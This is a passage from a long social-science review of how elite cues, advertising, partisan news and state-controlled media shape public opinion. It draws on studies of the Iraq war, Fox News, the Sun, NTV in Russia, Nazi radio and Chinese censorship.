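A defender of the model could reply that the accord failed because the flow of messages wasn't one-sided. Former Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau attacked the accord, as did the Reform Party in the west and the separatist parties in Quebec. These opponents were few compared with the accord's supporters, but the referendum campaign gave them plenty of attention, and some were highly credible to the voters they addressed. Mulroney was also deeply unpopular, which should have weakened the yes side if the findings on American presidents apply to Canada.

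This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the theory harder to test. Two senators spoke and voted against the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, yet Zaller still treats 1964 as a time of consensus. If a few opponents are enough to rule out consensus in cases where the theory fails, the same standard should apply to cases that support it.

Unlike a war or a price freeze, the accord also combined many changes, so a person who strongly disliked one of them had a reason to vote no. Many Quebecers thought it gave their province too little, while many other Canadians thought it gave Quebec too much. Leaders had accepted parts they disliked in return for concessions, but voters had no such reason to accept the parts they disliked.

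### Democrats and the Iraq War

American opinion before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003 presents a different problem for the theory. More than 90 percent of Republicans supported the war, but in many polls fewer than half of Democrats did. Hayes and Guardino, in *Influence from Abroad* (2013), call this the widest partisan gap at the start of any major war in modern American history. The gap before the 1991 Gulf War was about 20 points. Yet Democratic leaders did not campaign visibly against the 2003 invasion, and the news contained very little criticism from them.

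Zaller answers that informed Democrats knew how many of their representatives had voted against the war. This explanation holds only if a vote in October still counted as a cue the following March. Hayes and Guardino (2011) think the opposition came from abroad. American news often reported objections from French leaders, British politicians and United Nations officials. In *The Influence of Foreign Voices on U.S. Public Opinion*, they combined an analysis of news coverage from August 2002 to March 2003 with opinion surveys. They found that Democrats and independents, especially the politically aware, responded to the foreign critics.

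Hayes and Guardino's finding conflicts with that of Page and colleagues, who found that foreigners had no effect on American opinion. Both findings can be true if, as Hayes and Guardino suggest, people turn to foreign critics only when nobody at home is making an argument they're inclined to accept. But Hayes and Guardino couldn't randomly assign people to hear the foreign critics, and a well-informed Democrat who knew what the French president thought of the war probably also knew about the October vote.

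Berinsky argues that Democrats could turn against the Iraq war without hearing anyone criticize it, because they knew President George W. Bush supported it and took that as a reason to oppose it. This fits the low support among Democrats, but Bush's war in Afghanistan had divided the parties very little at first. Dislike of Bush can't be the whole explanation unless it grew a great deal between the two wars, which may have happened as the unity after September 11 faded.

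A third possibility is that people judged the war by what they believed about Iraq. A finding by the political scientist Gary Jacobson, quoted by Good Authority, makes this hard to accept as the main explanation. Republicans who did not believe that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, or that its leader Saddam Hussein was involved in September 11, supported the war more than Democrats who believed both.

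*Should the Mass Public Follow Elite Opinion?* (Hochschild, 2012) reports that around the time of the invasion, between two-thirds and nine-tenths of Americans believed the narrower official claim that Iraq had such weapons, despite well-publicized doubts from the United Nations inspector. Support for invading rose in three series of polls after Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the evidence in February 2003. When no weapons turned up, opinion reversed, and by November over half thought Bush had lied or hidden important parts of what he knew.

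Democratic leaders' relative silence did not have the effect an endorsement would have had, whichever explanation of Democrats' opposition is right. People who distrust a president can resist his message without hearing their own side's leaders speak against it. Much of the public may therefore remain unpersuaded even when the messages from a country's own leaders are nearly one-sided.

Hochschild's other examples show that the public can ignore agreement among experts for years. Scientists' warnings about global warming grew stronger in the late 2000s, but the share of Americans who thought its effects had already begun fell from 61 percent in 2008 to 49 percent in 2011. The scientists agreed, but the public also heard from politicians, who were divided. Official warnings about smoking met less political resistance and were much more successful, but they worked slowly. Cigarette consumption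 per adult peaked in 1963 and took more than 40 years to fall by about 60 percent.

### Latent opinion and Zaller's retreat

Twenty years after his book, Zaller concluded that it had overstated what leaders can do. He still thought the receive-accept-sample model was sound, and that Berinsky and others had made the evidence for leaders' influence stronger than ever. But he now thought that leaders choose positions that follow latent opinion more often than the book had allowed. Latent opinion, a term from the political scientist V. O. Key, is the opinion people will hold later, often at the next election, once a policy has had its effects and the other party has attacked it.

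Zaller now saw Vietnam, his best example of leadership, differently. He presents evidence that both Johnson and his predecessor, John F. Kennedy, expected American involvement to fail. In 1963, Kennedy told a friendly journalist that the United States had no chance of staying in Vietnam, but that he couldn't give it up to the communists and still be reelected. Polls at the time showed no deep commitment to Vietnam among voters, but Kennedy was judging from the recent past, when Democrats had suffered for seeming to lose China to communism.

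On this account, political leaders' consensus in 1964 was partly a response to public opinion. Johnson's speeches and the vote in Congress may well have won over people who wouldn't otherwise have supported the war. But the country was strongly anticommunist, and nobody knows how many people would have followed if the same leaders had united behind letting South Vietnam fall. Zaller suspects that Kennedy and Johnson never tried this because they expected to fail.

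Zaller sees the same calculation among Democrats in October 2002. A Gallup poll that September found 79 percent of Americans would support invading Iraq if other countries took part, but only 38 percent if the United States had to do it alone. Several leading Democratic senators first insisted on waiting for the United Nations, apparently the popular position, but then voted for Bush's resolution. A party strategist quoted in the *Washington Post* said every House Democrat facing a tough race planned to do the same. Zaller infers that these Democrats didn't expect voters to stick to their poll answers once Republicans accused the party of weakness.

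Latent opinion is hard to test because nobody can measure it when leaders make their choice. If a researcher infers it from what politicians do, it will explain any decision they make. Kennedy's fear shows only what he believed about voters, and the Democrats of 2002 may have drawn too strong a lesson from 1991, when most of the party voted against a war that turned out to be popular. Zaller admits that reading history can mislead as badly as reading polls, but he thinks history supports the generalization that voters are easily alarmed by foreign threats and punish politicians who seem weak.

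Zaller also gave up his book's account of where leaders' ideas come from, in which experts debated a question on its merits and politicians passed on their conclusions. He now gives the leading role to interest groups and activists, who work their way into a party and push it to adopt their cause. He writes that some of the public attitudes parties must deal with, such as racism, fear of communism and hatred of taxes, are very hard to change. Leaders can sometimes shift them, he argues, but often choose not to try.

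## Measured effects when one side has more media or advertising

When leaders agree, the whole country usually hears the same messages, so researchers have no comparison group. They can make comparisons in contests where chance or geography gave one side more advertising or friendlier news in some places than in others. The results show how much one side gains when the balance of messages shifts in its favor, but not what an unopposed campaign would achieve, because the rival side kept campaigning in all these contests.

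### Advertising in Texas

The best-known experiment on television advertising took place in January 2006, when Governor Rick Perry of Texas was running for reelection. His campaign let researchers randomize about $2 million of television and radio advertising (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011, *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*). In 18 media markets, each an area served by the same local stations, they randomly chose when the television ads would start and how many would run. Interviewers phoned voters every day and asked about the candidates without mentioning the ads.

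According to J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, Perry's standing was 4.73 points higher on average in weeks when his television ads ran, and about 6 points higher at the maximum volume. A week later, the average gain was gone (the estimate was −0.17 points). Radio ads had no significant effect. At the maximum volume, television cost less than $5 per voter persuaded, but the primary wasn't until March, after the gains had faded.

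The ad showed sweeping landscapes while Perry said how proud he was of Texas. It gave viewers few new reasons to vote for him and may only have reminded them of things they already liked or, in Zaller's terms, made existing considerations more accessible. That would help explain why the ad's effect faded so quickly.

### Advertising across market borders

Campaigns rarely let researchers randomize their ads, so most studies compare neighboring areas in different media markets. Indiana and Cambria counties in Pennsylvania, for example, are largely rural neighbors that both gave Mitt Romney about 58 percent of the vote in 2012. But Indiana County gets its television from Pittsburgh, and Cambria County gets its from Johnstown and Altoona. Campaigns buy ads for a whole market, usually with its cities in mind, so the two counties can see different numbers of ads for reasons unrelated to their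 own voters.

Gregory Huber and Kevin Arceneaux used market borders to study the 2000 presidential race and found that ads influenced voting partly by changing people's views of the candidates. Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti used the same method to study the next three presidential races. When one side's advertising advantage grew by one standard deviation, the margin between the candidates shifted in that side's favor by about half a percentage point.

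Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022), in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, extended the comparison to more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018. They measured one party's lead in ads over the last 64 days of each campaign. The table gives their estimates for border counties and the average number of ads for the Democrat. The last column is the product of the two, which assumes that every ad has the same effect.

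| Office | Vote share gained from a 100-ad lead (points) | Average number of ads for the Democrat | Implied value of all those ads (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 0.018 | 1,596 | 0.3 |
| Senator | 0.038 | 1,541 | 0.6 |
| Governor | 0.055 | 1,592 | 0.9 |
| House member | 0.084 | 375 | 0.3 |
| State attorney general | 0.192 | 264 | 0.5 |
| State treasurer | 0.352 | 86 | 0.3 |

A hundred-ad lead has almost 20 times as much effect on the vote in a race for treasurer as in one for president. Sides and colleagues attribute this to persuasion, since voters know little about candidates for treasurer and can learn something new from an ad. If the ads had mainly brought one party's supporters to the polls, they would have helped its candidates for every office on the ballot, but the researchers found little sign of this.

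The last column gives a rough estimate of how much an average television campaign would gain if the other side ran no ads. The gain is less than one point in every race. Even the largest lead in the presidential data, about 10,500 ads, would be worth only about 1.9 points. The contest model's illustrative figure of 12 points looks far too high for late television ads in a presidential race.

However, the calculation assumes that each ad has about the same effect. Sides and colleagues found little evidence of diminishing returns except at very high volumes, but they note that rivals typically match each other's advertising. If the first ads to reach an audience have a much larger effect than later ones, that difference could easily fail to appear in data from races where both sides are already advertising.

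The border estimates are also much smaller than the gains in Texas, partly because they measure the effect that remains on election day rather than opinion while the ads are running. Sides and colleagues found that ads from September and October affected the result about equally, while summer ads had no effect. September ads couldn't affect a November vote if every ad's effect disappeared within a week, so a small part of the effect may last, perhaps too small for the Texas polls to detect.

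Campaigns advertise most where they expect to do well, so simple comparisons can overstate the effect of ads. When Sides and colleagues compared all counties and adjusted only for the year, a 100-ad lead in a presidential race appeared to add 0.158 points, almost nine times the border estimate.

### Reaching people the other side misses

Reaching people the other side does not reach may matter more than running more ads. In a 1996 chapter, *The Myth of Massive Media Impact Revived*, Zaller argued that the mass media have very large effects, which become visible where some people hear only one candidate's messages. In most big races, nearly everyone who hears one side also hears the other.

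Suppose hearing only one candidate's case wins over 10 percent of the people who hear it, while hearing both has no net effect. Candidate A reaches 90 percent of voters and B independently reaches 30 percent. Then 63 percent of voters hear only A and 3 percent hear only B, so A gains a net 6 points. If B also reached 90 percent, A's advantage would disappear. If A then bought enough ads to reach 99 percent, A would gain only 0.9 points.

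Barari and Rothschild (2021), in *How Republicans and Incumbents Dominate Earned Media in Elections*, counted mentions of candidates on local television news between 2014 and 2020. Incumbents got more coverage than their challengers in almost 90 percent of House and Senate races. They also compared counties on either side of television market borders and found that a lead in news mentions often gained a candidate slightly more votes than an equal lead in ads.

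Barari and Rothschild estimate that a lead of 100 news mentions is worth roughly one or two points of vote margin. This is many times the effect Sides and colleagues found for 100 ads in the same kinds of race, although the two studies use much the same method. Barari and Rothschild's comparison of news with ads is therefore more informative than the size of either effect.

In *Exploiting a Rare Communication Shift to Document the Persuasive Power*, Ladd and Lenz (2009) point out a limit to Zaller's argument. Some of the most convincing studies of news persuasion, including his, examined policy opinions or primary votes. Voters in a national election may be harder to persuade because they can follow their party.

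### Fox News and the persuasion rate

Fox News, a conservative cable channel, started in October 1996. Most towns had a single cable company with limited channel space, and neighboring companies added Fox in different years. By the November 2000 election, about 20 percent of towns with cable carried it. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, compared how the vote changed in 9,256 towns with and without the channel.

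The Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 points more in towns that had Fox than in towns without it. That amounted to about 200,000 votes nationwide, probably enough to decide the close election of 2000. The towns with Fox had not been shifting toward the Republicans before it arrived. The channel also raised the Republican vote by about 0.7 points in Senate races, most of which it hardly covered, so it seems to have changed viewers' general political leanings and not only their opinion of George W. Bush.

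An effect of half a point across a town could mean that Fox persuaded a few of its many viewers or many of its few viewers. Researchers separate these possibilities with the persuasion rate, which is the share of people who received a message, and did not already agree with it, whom the message won over. In its simplest form it is

persuasion rate = (y₁ − y₀) / [(e₁ − e₀) × (1 − y₀)]

where y₁ is the share of people who vote the way the message recommends in the group with more access to it, and y₀ is the share in the comparison group. The shares of each group that actually receive the message are e₁ and e₀.

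DellaVigna and Kaplan calculate Fox's persuasion rate with a formula that also accounts for turnout. In one comparison, access to Fox raised the Republican vote by 0.42 percentage points and the share of people who watched the channel by 12.7 points. Dividing the first number by the second gives 3.3 percent, and adjusting for turnout and existing Republican voters raises this to 3.4 percent. A comparison within counties gives 8.3 percent.

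These rates are based on an audience of everyone who remembered watching Fox in the past week. Counting only people who watched for at least half an hour in a week makes the audience much smaller and raises the rates to between 12 and 28 percent. The number of votes is the same in both calculations, so a high persuasion rate can partly reflect a narrow definition of the audience.

Fox's effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels, possibly because opposing messages offset it or because people with more choice watched less Fox. CNN and the main networks were available in every town, so viewers got a one-sided flow only if they chose it.

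Fox's effect had not faded by 2004. DellaVigna and Kaplan explain in *The Political Impact of Media Bias* that if viewers had initially mistaken a slanted channel for a neutral one, they should have learned to discount it, and its influence should have shrunk. Its persistence suggests that people don't fully correct for slant even when they could know about it. But Fox was still broadcasting to a growing audience, so the result doesn't show that the effect would have lasted if the channel had closed.

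Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) used another accidental influence on cable viewing, a channel's position in the lineup. People watch a channel more when its number is low. Among people who watched more Fox News because of its position, an extra 2.5 minutes a week raised the Republican presidential vote by 0.3 points. The estimate for the liberal channel MSNBC was about zero but imprecise.

They also estimated how Republican presidential candidates would have done if Fox News had not existed. According to the Benton Institute's *A New study shows that Fox News is more powerful*, their share of the votes cast for the two main parties would have fallen by 3.59 points in 2004 and by 6.34 points in 2008. Yurukoglu said the estimates were quite uncertain and higher than he would have guessed. The estimates extrapolate from small differences in viewing to the removal of a whole channel, which nobody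 has observed.

### The Sun changes sides

Britain's best-selling newspaper, the *Sun*, had strongly supported the Conservatives for years, but at the start of the 1997 election campaign it unexpectedly endorsed Tony Blair's Labour Party, reportedly on the orders of its owner, Rupert Murdoch. Three smaller papers that had endorsed no party in 1992 also endorsed Labour.

Ladd and Lenz used a survey that had interviewed the same people several times since 1992. They compared 211 voters who were already reading one of the four papers before the switch with 1,382 who weren't. Labour's share rose from 38.9 to 58.3 percent among the readers and from 32.2 to 43.0 percent among the others, a difference of 8.6 points. Adjusting for differences between the groups gives estimates of up to 14 points. For people who had read one of these papers at every interview, the estimates range from 12.7 to 25.7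 points.

If the readers had shifted as much as everyone else, Labour's share among them would have risen by 10.8 points to 49.7 percent, leaving 50.3 percent who would not have voted Labour. The papers raised Labour's share by another 8.6 points. Since all the readers received the message, the persuasion rate is 8.6 / 50.3, or about 17 percent.

Few political messages persuade so many people, and there are several possible reasons why this one did. The *Sun*'s readers stopped getting Conservative messages as well as starting to get Labour ones, so the balance changed more than it would have if a neutral paper had endorsed Labour. Conservatives were also used to trusting the paper. And Labour was already popular, so some readers may have needed little persuasion.

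Ladd and Lenz can't rule out that *Sun* readers would have moved more than others without the endorsement, though earlier interviews with those readers give little sign of it. Pippa Norris and colleagues had found no link between reading the *Sun* and changing one's vote in 1997, but their first interviews took place after the endorsement, so they would have missed any immediate effect. Ladd and Lenz's last interviews took place after the election and don't show how long the effect lasted.

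The national effect was much smaller than the effect on readers, and much smaller than Labour's winning margin of more than 12 points. About 13 percent of the people surveyed read one of the four papers, so an effect of 8.6 to 14 points among them equals 1.2 to 1.9 points of the national vote. *'It's The Sun wot won it'* (2016), a separate study of Sun readers, puts the gain at about 525,000 votes, under 2 percent of those cast.

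In 2005, Alan Gerber, Dean Karlan and Daniel Bergan gave randomly chosen households in Virginia a free subscription to either the liberal-leaning *Washington Post* or the conservative *Washington Times*. After that year's election for governor, 36.3 percent of the *Post* group said in a survey that they had voted for the Democrat, compared with 29.1 percent of people who got neither paper. The *Times* group also leaned more Democratic, but the difference was not statistically significant. Republicans faced scandals at the time, so the news itself may have mattered more than how each paper presented it.

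### Liverpool without the Sun

The *Sun* is also the best case of a slanted message disappearing. In April 1989, 97 Liverpool football supporters suffered fatal injuries in a crush at Hillsborough stadium in Sheffield. The newspaper falsely blamed the supporters and accused them of robbing the dead. People across Merseyside, the county around Liverpool, stopped buying it, and the boycott continues. *Tabloid Media Campaigns and Public Opinion* (Foos and Bischof, 2022) uses the boycott to study opinion on the European Union (EU), an issue unrelated to the boycott.

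Between 1996 and 2016, 92 percent of the *Sun*'s editorials on the EU were negative, compared with 10 percent of those in its rival, the *Daily Mirror*. Many of the *Sun*'s former readers on Merseyside took up the *Mirror*, which seldom wrote editorials about Europe, so the boycott mostly removed one side's messages and added few from the other.

Foos and Bischof used annual surveys from 1983 to 2004 to compare Merseyside with the rest of northern England. Support for leaving the EU fell on Merseyside relative to the other areas, most among working-class people and those who came of age during the boycott. A skeptical UnHerd article (2019) puts the estimated drop at 8 to 15 points, and Press Gazette quotes a figure of around 11 from an early version of the study.

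This effect is surprisingly large, because the share of people who said they read the *Sun* fell by only 11 points, from 18 to 7 percent. If the boycott affected only people who gave up the paper, an 8-point drop would mean that about three-quarters of them changed their minds about Europe, and a 15-point drop would be impossible. The boycott could also have affected people who talked with former readers or used to read someone else's copy. Other changes in Merseyside may have contributed too, such as the large European grants it began to receive in the mid-1990s. The direction of the effect is believable, but its size probably isn't a good guide to what one newspaper can do.

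### Independent television in Russia

The largest effect on votes across a whole population comes from Russia's parliamentary election of December 1999. NTV was then the only national television channel independent of the government, and about three-quarters of the population could receive it. Its reach depended largely on where Soviet engineers had put transmitters for an educational channel. In *Media and Political Persuasion*, Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2011) compared places with and without the signal.

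Access to NTV lowered the vote for Unity, the government's party, by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined vote for the main opposition parties by 6.3 points. Turnout fell by 3.8 points. Unity won about 23 percent of the vote nationally, so an 8.9-point loss was large relative to its support.

Russians without NTV got their national television news from channels that favored the government, so adding one channel changed the balance far more for them than adding Fox did for Americans. This fits Zaller's argument well, since many people heard the opposition's case only through NTV. But Unity was also just a few months old, and few Russians had lasting party loyalties. NTV might have had a much smaller effect on voters who had supported the same party for decades.

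### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

All these media studies except the one on newspaper subscriptions rely on accidents of geography, timing or ownership. Broockman and Kalla ran a randomized experiment. In September 2020, they offered a random group of regular Fox viewers $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week. After a month, this group was 5 percentage points more likely than other Fox viewers to believe that people suffer from long Covid, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail.

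The Fox viewers who were paid to watch CNN were loyal partisans in the last months of a presidential race, and campaign ads hardly change such people's views. Watching CNN may have affected them partly because the two channels covered different subjects, so they heard things on CNN that they hadn't heard on Fox. When the payments ended, most went back to Fox, and about two months later the effects had largely faded.

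### Do effects grow with the imbalance?

The next table compares the main results. The effects are in percentage points, but some are averages over everyone in an area and others apply only to people who received the message.

| Study | Advantage | Measured among | Effect (points) | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerber and colleagues | Perry's television ads | Voters in markets with ads | 4.7 on average, 6 at most | Gone within a week |
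| Sides and colleagues | Swing of about 2,800 presidential ads | Border counties | 0.5 | Still there on election day |
| DellaVigna and Kaplan | Fox News on local cable | Whole towns | 0.4 to 0.7 | No fading by 2004, with Fox still on air |
| Ladd and Lenz | Four newspapers back Labour | Readers | 8.6 to 14 | Measured once |
| Foos and Bischof | Boycott of the *Sun* | All of Merseyside | 8 to 15 | Measured until 2004, with the boycott continuing |
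| Enikolopov and colleagues | Access to NTV | Areas with the signal | 8.9 | Measured once |
| Broockman and Kalla | CNN in place of some Fox | Participants | 5 and 7 on two questions | Largely faded in about two months |

Within single studies, a bigger advantage usually brought a bigger effect. Perry gained most at the maximum volume of ads, vote share rose steadily as a candidate's lead in ads grew, and regular readers of the papers that switched to Labour moved further toward the party than occasional readers did. The last comparison is the weakest because people choose how regularly they read a paper.

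Comparisons between studies are weaker evidence. NTV had a large effect in Russia, where the other national channels favored the government, and Fox had a small one in the United States, where people had many sources of news. We would expect this pattern if imbalance matters, but the two countries also differed in party loyalty and in how many people watched each channel. No study varied the imbalance from none to complete while holding everything else fixed.

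It is unknown whether the effects of one side's messages rise steadily as the other side sends fewer or jump once it sends none. The formula for survey answers in Zaller's model implies that one side's share of the answers rises more slowly as its lead grows, without a jump. Zaller's argument about reach suggests counting the people who hear only one side, and a large lead in messages may barely increase that number.

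### Years of news and weeks of ads

Much of the apparent advantage of slanted news over advertising comes from how researchers report their results. Fox News added 0.4 to 0.7 points to the Republican vote across whole towns, about as much as a large swing in presidential ads added across whole counties. But Fox had a far smaller audience, since most people who watch television in a contested state see campaign ads, so news probably does have a larger effect per person reached.

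One likely reason is that a news outlet keeps replacing what people forget. Suppose each week of messages, whether from ads or a newspaper, moves an audience by half a point, and 90 percent of the accumulated effect survives to the following week. A three-week ad campaign would move opinion by about 1.4 points, and two months after it ended, about half a point would be left. A newspaper that continued indefinitely would bring the total effect close to 5 points (0.5 / 0.1) and keep it there.

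The CNN experiment fits this explanation. Viewers' opinions changed during a month of watching a different channel, then changed back after they returned to their usual one. The lasting effect of Fox would then depend on people continuing to watch it. But forgetting can't fully explain the effect on Merseyside, which was strongest among people who grew up without the *Sun*. They may have formed their first opinions about Europe from different messages, and early opinions can be hard to change.

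The audience's attitude may matter too. Viewers know that a campaign ad is meant to win their vote, whereas many people bought the *Sun* for its sport and celebrity stories and came across its views on Europe by accident. Readers' views on Europe were also easier to change than their votes in a general election, because for much of this period most readers had no strong opinion on Europe and party loyalty guided them less. The *Sun* kept attacking the EU even while it supported Labour.

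In a country with many outlets, such effects reach only part of the public. Prior (2013), in *Media and Political Polarization*, reviewed the American evidence and concluded that most large outlets were centrist. Heavily one-sided news may have reached mostly a small group of very politically involved people, many of whom already had firm opinions. Prior found no firm evidence that partisan media had made ordinary Americans more partisan.

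## State control of the media

State-controlled media are the closest existing thing to a lasting one-sided flow of information. In a country with many news outlets, people who dislike one can turn to another, but a government that controls most outlets can reach nearly everyone and keep out most criticism for decades. The effects are hard to measure because such governments usually control elections too, and people may be afraid to tell pollsters what they think.

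### How governments build a one-sided flow

Owning an outlet mainly affects whether people receive the government's messages. In the early 1930s, Germans listened to the radio mostly for sport, entertainment and culture, and heard political content as well. After taking power in 1933, the Nazis enlarged this audience by ordering the mass production of a cheap receiver, exempting more people from the subscription fee and organizing group listening (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015, *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*). The share of households with a radio rose from 33 percent in 1934 to 65 percent in 1938. Ownership can also make a message easier to accept. If a familiar outlet changes hands without its audience knowing, people have no cue to resist its messages.

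Censorship makes people more likely to accept the government's messages because it keeps them from hearing opposing ones and learning which claims are in dispute. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) describes how censorship works in China. Domestic outlets censor themselves or follow orders from the Communist Party's propaganda department, social media platforms filter keywords and delete posts, and a system called the Great Firewall blocks foreign websites. During the study, it blocked nine of the world's 20 most popular news sites.

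A government can also flood the remaining channels with its own material. When it already sends most of the messages, adding more helps it mainly if this stops people from noticing its critics. Dai and Li (2023) write in *Opinion Extremity Predicted by Media Exposure, Information Processing Mode, and Issue Sophistication* that the Chinese government promotes its own positions partly to draw attention away from dissent.

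Punishment stops people from producing opposing messages in the first place. It also discourages friends and neighbors from passing on what they know, so conversation no longer makes up for one-sided news. And it can change what people tell a pollster without changing the considerations in their minds.

### Who supports an authoritarian government

Barbara Geddes and John Zaller tested the receive-accept-sample model on a dictatorship in *Sources of Popular Support for Authoritarian Regimes* (1989). They used an early-1970s survey of Brazilians, taken when a military government censored the press. Support for the government was highest among people with fairly high political awareness, and lower among both the least and the most aware. They argued that the least aware had missed much of the government's message, while the most aware had heard it but could resist it.

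This is the hump-shaped pattern that the one-message formula produces when people have cues, which suggests that censorship had not removed all the cues. Brazil had been a democracy until 1964, so well-informed people probably remembered the other side's arguments. A government that stayed in control for longer might not face this kind of resistance.

Economic growth is another possible explanation. Brazil's economy was growing by about 10 percent a year, and many middle-class Brazilians had reasons to approve of the government apart from its broadcasts. *Formal Models of Authoritarian Regimes* (2022) criticizes theorists for overlooking the possibility that rulers win support by providing what people value.

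Dai and Li surveyed 1,029 media users in China about the country's trade dispute with the United States, which Chinese media mostly blamed on the Americans. People who followed more news blamed the United States more strongly, and this link was about equally strong for traditional and new media. It was also no weaker among people who understood the issue well. That differs from the Brazilian result, but it fits Enns's argument that the balance of messages matters more than the amount a person takes in. The survey can't show whether the news persuaded people or attracted those who already blamed the United States.

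### German radio changes sides

German radio allows a better test because its political content changed twice within four years. Until 1929 it carried almost no politics. Then the governments of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the wars, began using it to promote their own side and kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. On January 30, 1933, Hitler became chancellor and took control of the stations. In the five weeks before the March election, Nazi officials spoke on the radio 28 times, compared with four times in the previous ten years. Hitler made 16 of the 28 broadcasts.

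Adena and colleagues compared districts with stronger and weaker radio signals, adjusting for population, distance to a large city, earlier voting and other differences. Signal strength was unrelated to the Nazi vote in 1928, when radio was still apolitical, which makes it more believable that the broadcasts caused the later differences. The table gives their estimates in percent.

| Election | Side that radio favored | Nazi vote | Estimated Nazi vote without radio |
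|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | The republic | 18.2 | 22.3 |
| March 1933 | The Nazis | 43.9 | 41.0 |

Radio hostile to the Nazis slowed their rise but did not come close to stopping it. They had won only 2.6 percent of the vote in 1928, and the Depression increased their support far more than the broadcasts reduced it. Radio accounted for 2.9 of the nearly 11 points they gained between November 1932 and March 1933, or about a quarter. The broadcasts switched from opposing the Nazis to supporting them during those months, so this effect combines the loss of the republic's message with the arrival of Hitler's. The government was also arresting Communist leaders, and Nazis were attacking Social Democratic meetings.

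If four voters listened on each subscription, the persuasion rate was 36.8 percent for the republic's broadcasts in 1930 and 9.8 percent for the Nazis' in 1933. The Nazi campaign was shorter and aimed mainly at poor workers, who seldom owned radios. It is also easier to talk people out of voting for a party than into it, since they can just stay at home. The republic's higher rate therefore doesn't mean that the democrats were better propagandists.

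Radio had a much larger estimated effect on party membership. Adena and colleagues calculate that 58 percent of the people who joined the Nazi party between February and May 1933 did so because of radio. This seems too high to be an effect of persuasion alone. Membership of a ruling party brings jobs and protection, and listeners also learned from the broadcasts who was now in charge.

### When propaganda backfires

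By the summer of 1933, the Nazis had outlawed all other parties and closed the independent newspapers. Later election results don't measure opinion, so the researchers measured behavior instead, counting antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* and deportations of Jews before 1942, many of which followed denunciations by other Germans. An increase of one standard deviation in a city's radio signal raised letters by 22 percent and deportations by 21 percent.

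These averages combine opposite effects in different places. In cities where residents had carried out pogroms against Jews during the Black Death, in 1349, radio's effect was 2.6 to 3.8 times the average. In cities that had a Jewish community then but no pogrom, a stronger signal reduced deportations by 28 percent and letters by 45 percent. Adena and colleagues think that listeners there recognized the broadcasts as false and trusted the regime less as a result. Some may have been more willing to hide Jews.

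The reversal also helps to show that the broadcasts changed minds. If they had only let people who already hated Jews know that they could now act without punishment, denunciations could hardly have fallen.

The one-message formula does not allow for such a backfire, and Coppock found no sign of one in his experiments. But his participants read arguments about matters such as taxes, and few would have thought the writer evil for making them. The German evidence is also limited, because pogroms six centuries earlier are a very indirect measure of what people believed in the 1930s. Cities without pogroms may have differed in other ways that made denunciation less common.

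### A new textbook in China

Schools nearly guarantee that a government's message is received, because students have to learn the material for their exams. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new high school politics textbooks with the stated aim of shaping students' beliefs. Provinces adopted them in different years, so students who entered high school one year apart could study different books.

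*Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University students and compared those who had used the new books with those who had used the old ones, allowing for differences between provinces and between age groups. As the government wanted, students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought bribery less common, considered China more democratic, and were more skeptical of free markets and of unrestrained democracy.

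Other parts of the curriculum had no clear effect on students' sense of national identity and made them less favorable to environmental protection, which the government wanted them to support. The environmental result is evidence that the students weren't just reciting the textbook, since students trying to give the approved answer would have supported environmental protection too. Students' political activity hardly changed, though they had few opportunities for any. They invested less in stocks and bonds, which fits their greater distrust of markets.

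These students could read other views online and knew that the Communist Party had political reasons for what it taught, but this did not fully protect them from its influence. Cantoni and colleagues compared two official curricula, so they measured only the effect of a change in emphasis within a one-sided flow of information. The effect of the whole flow could be much larger.

### Free access that students did not use

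If censorship works only by keeping information out, people should seek that information as soon as they can reach it. Chen and Yang tested this with about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities, starting in late 2015. They gave a randomly chosen group 18 months of free access to software for getting past the Great Firewall and recorded which foreign sites the students visited.

Of the students who received only the software, 55 percent activated it. When the researchers offered free accounts on a video streaming service in the same way, 86 percent of students activated them within a week. The students who actively used the software spent their time on sites such as Google, YouTube and Facebook, and fewer than 5 percent of them regularly read foreign news.

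The researchers also encouraged some students to read foreign news for four months. Newsletters about foreign outlets had little effect, but quizzes with small cash rewards raised the time users of the software spent on the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition to 5.6 minutes a week. Students kept reading it after the payments stopped. About 23 percent of those newly exposed to foreign news later paid to keep their access.

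Their opinions also changed. According to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research center, their trust in the government was 21.3 percent lower than that of students who had not been reading uncensored news. They rated the government's political performance 1.31 points lower on a ten-point scale and were 64 percent more likely to plan on graduate school abroad. Chen and Yang calculate that, across all the outcomes, access and encouragement together moved the median student from the 47th percentile to the 55th.

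The students' views changed with only a few minutes of exposure a week, which fits the two-message model's prediction that even a weak opposing stream can undo much of a dominant one. The result also resembles the effect of adding NTV to Russia's pro-government channels. But the students' views moved by only part of the range of opinion on campus, and years of official messages still had some influence. Unlike the Fox viewers whom Broockman and Kalla paid to watch CNN, these students kept up their new habit, so the effects had less chance to fade.

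Chen and Yang think students had ignored foreign news because they underestimated its value. Fear was probably not the main reason, since small payments would hardly persuade someone who expected punishment. A censor can therefore keep most people away from foreign news without blocking every way to reach it. Software for getting past the firewall cost up to $25 a month, and some was free, yet only about 3 percent of Chinese internet users regularly paid for it.

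Demand for uncensored information can rise quickly if censors block something people already want. Chen and Yang cite work by William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts on China's sudden block of Instagram in September 2014. Many users got software to bypass the block so they could keep seeing their friends' photographs, and then visited other blocked sites for the first time. A government takes a similar risk if it makes a popular channel too dull or too obviously slanted, because viewers may leave for something it doesn't control.

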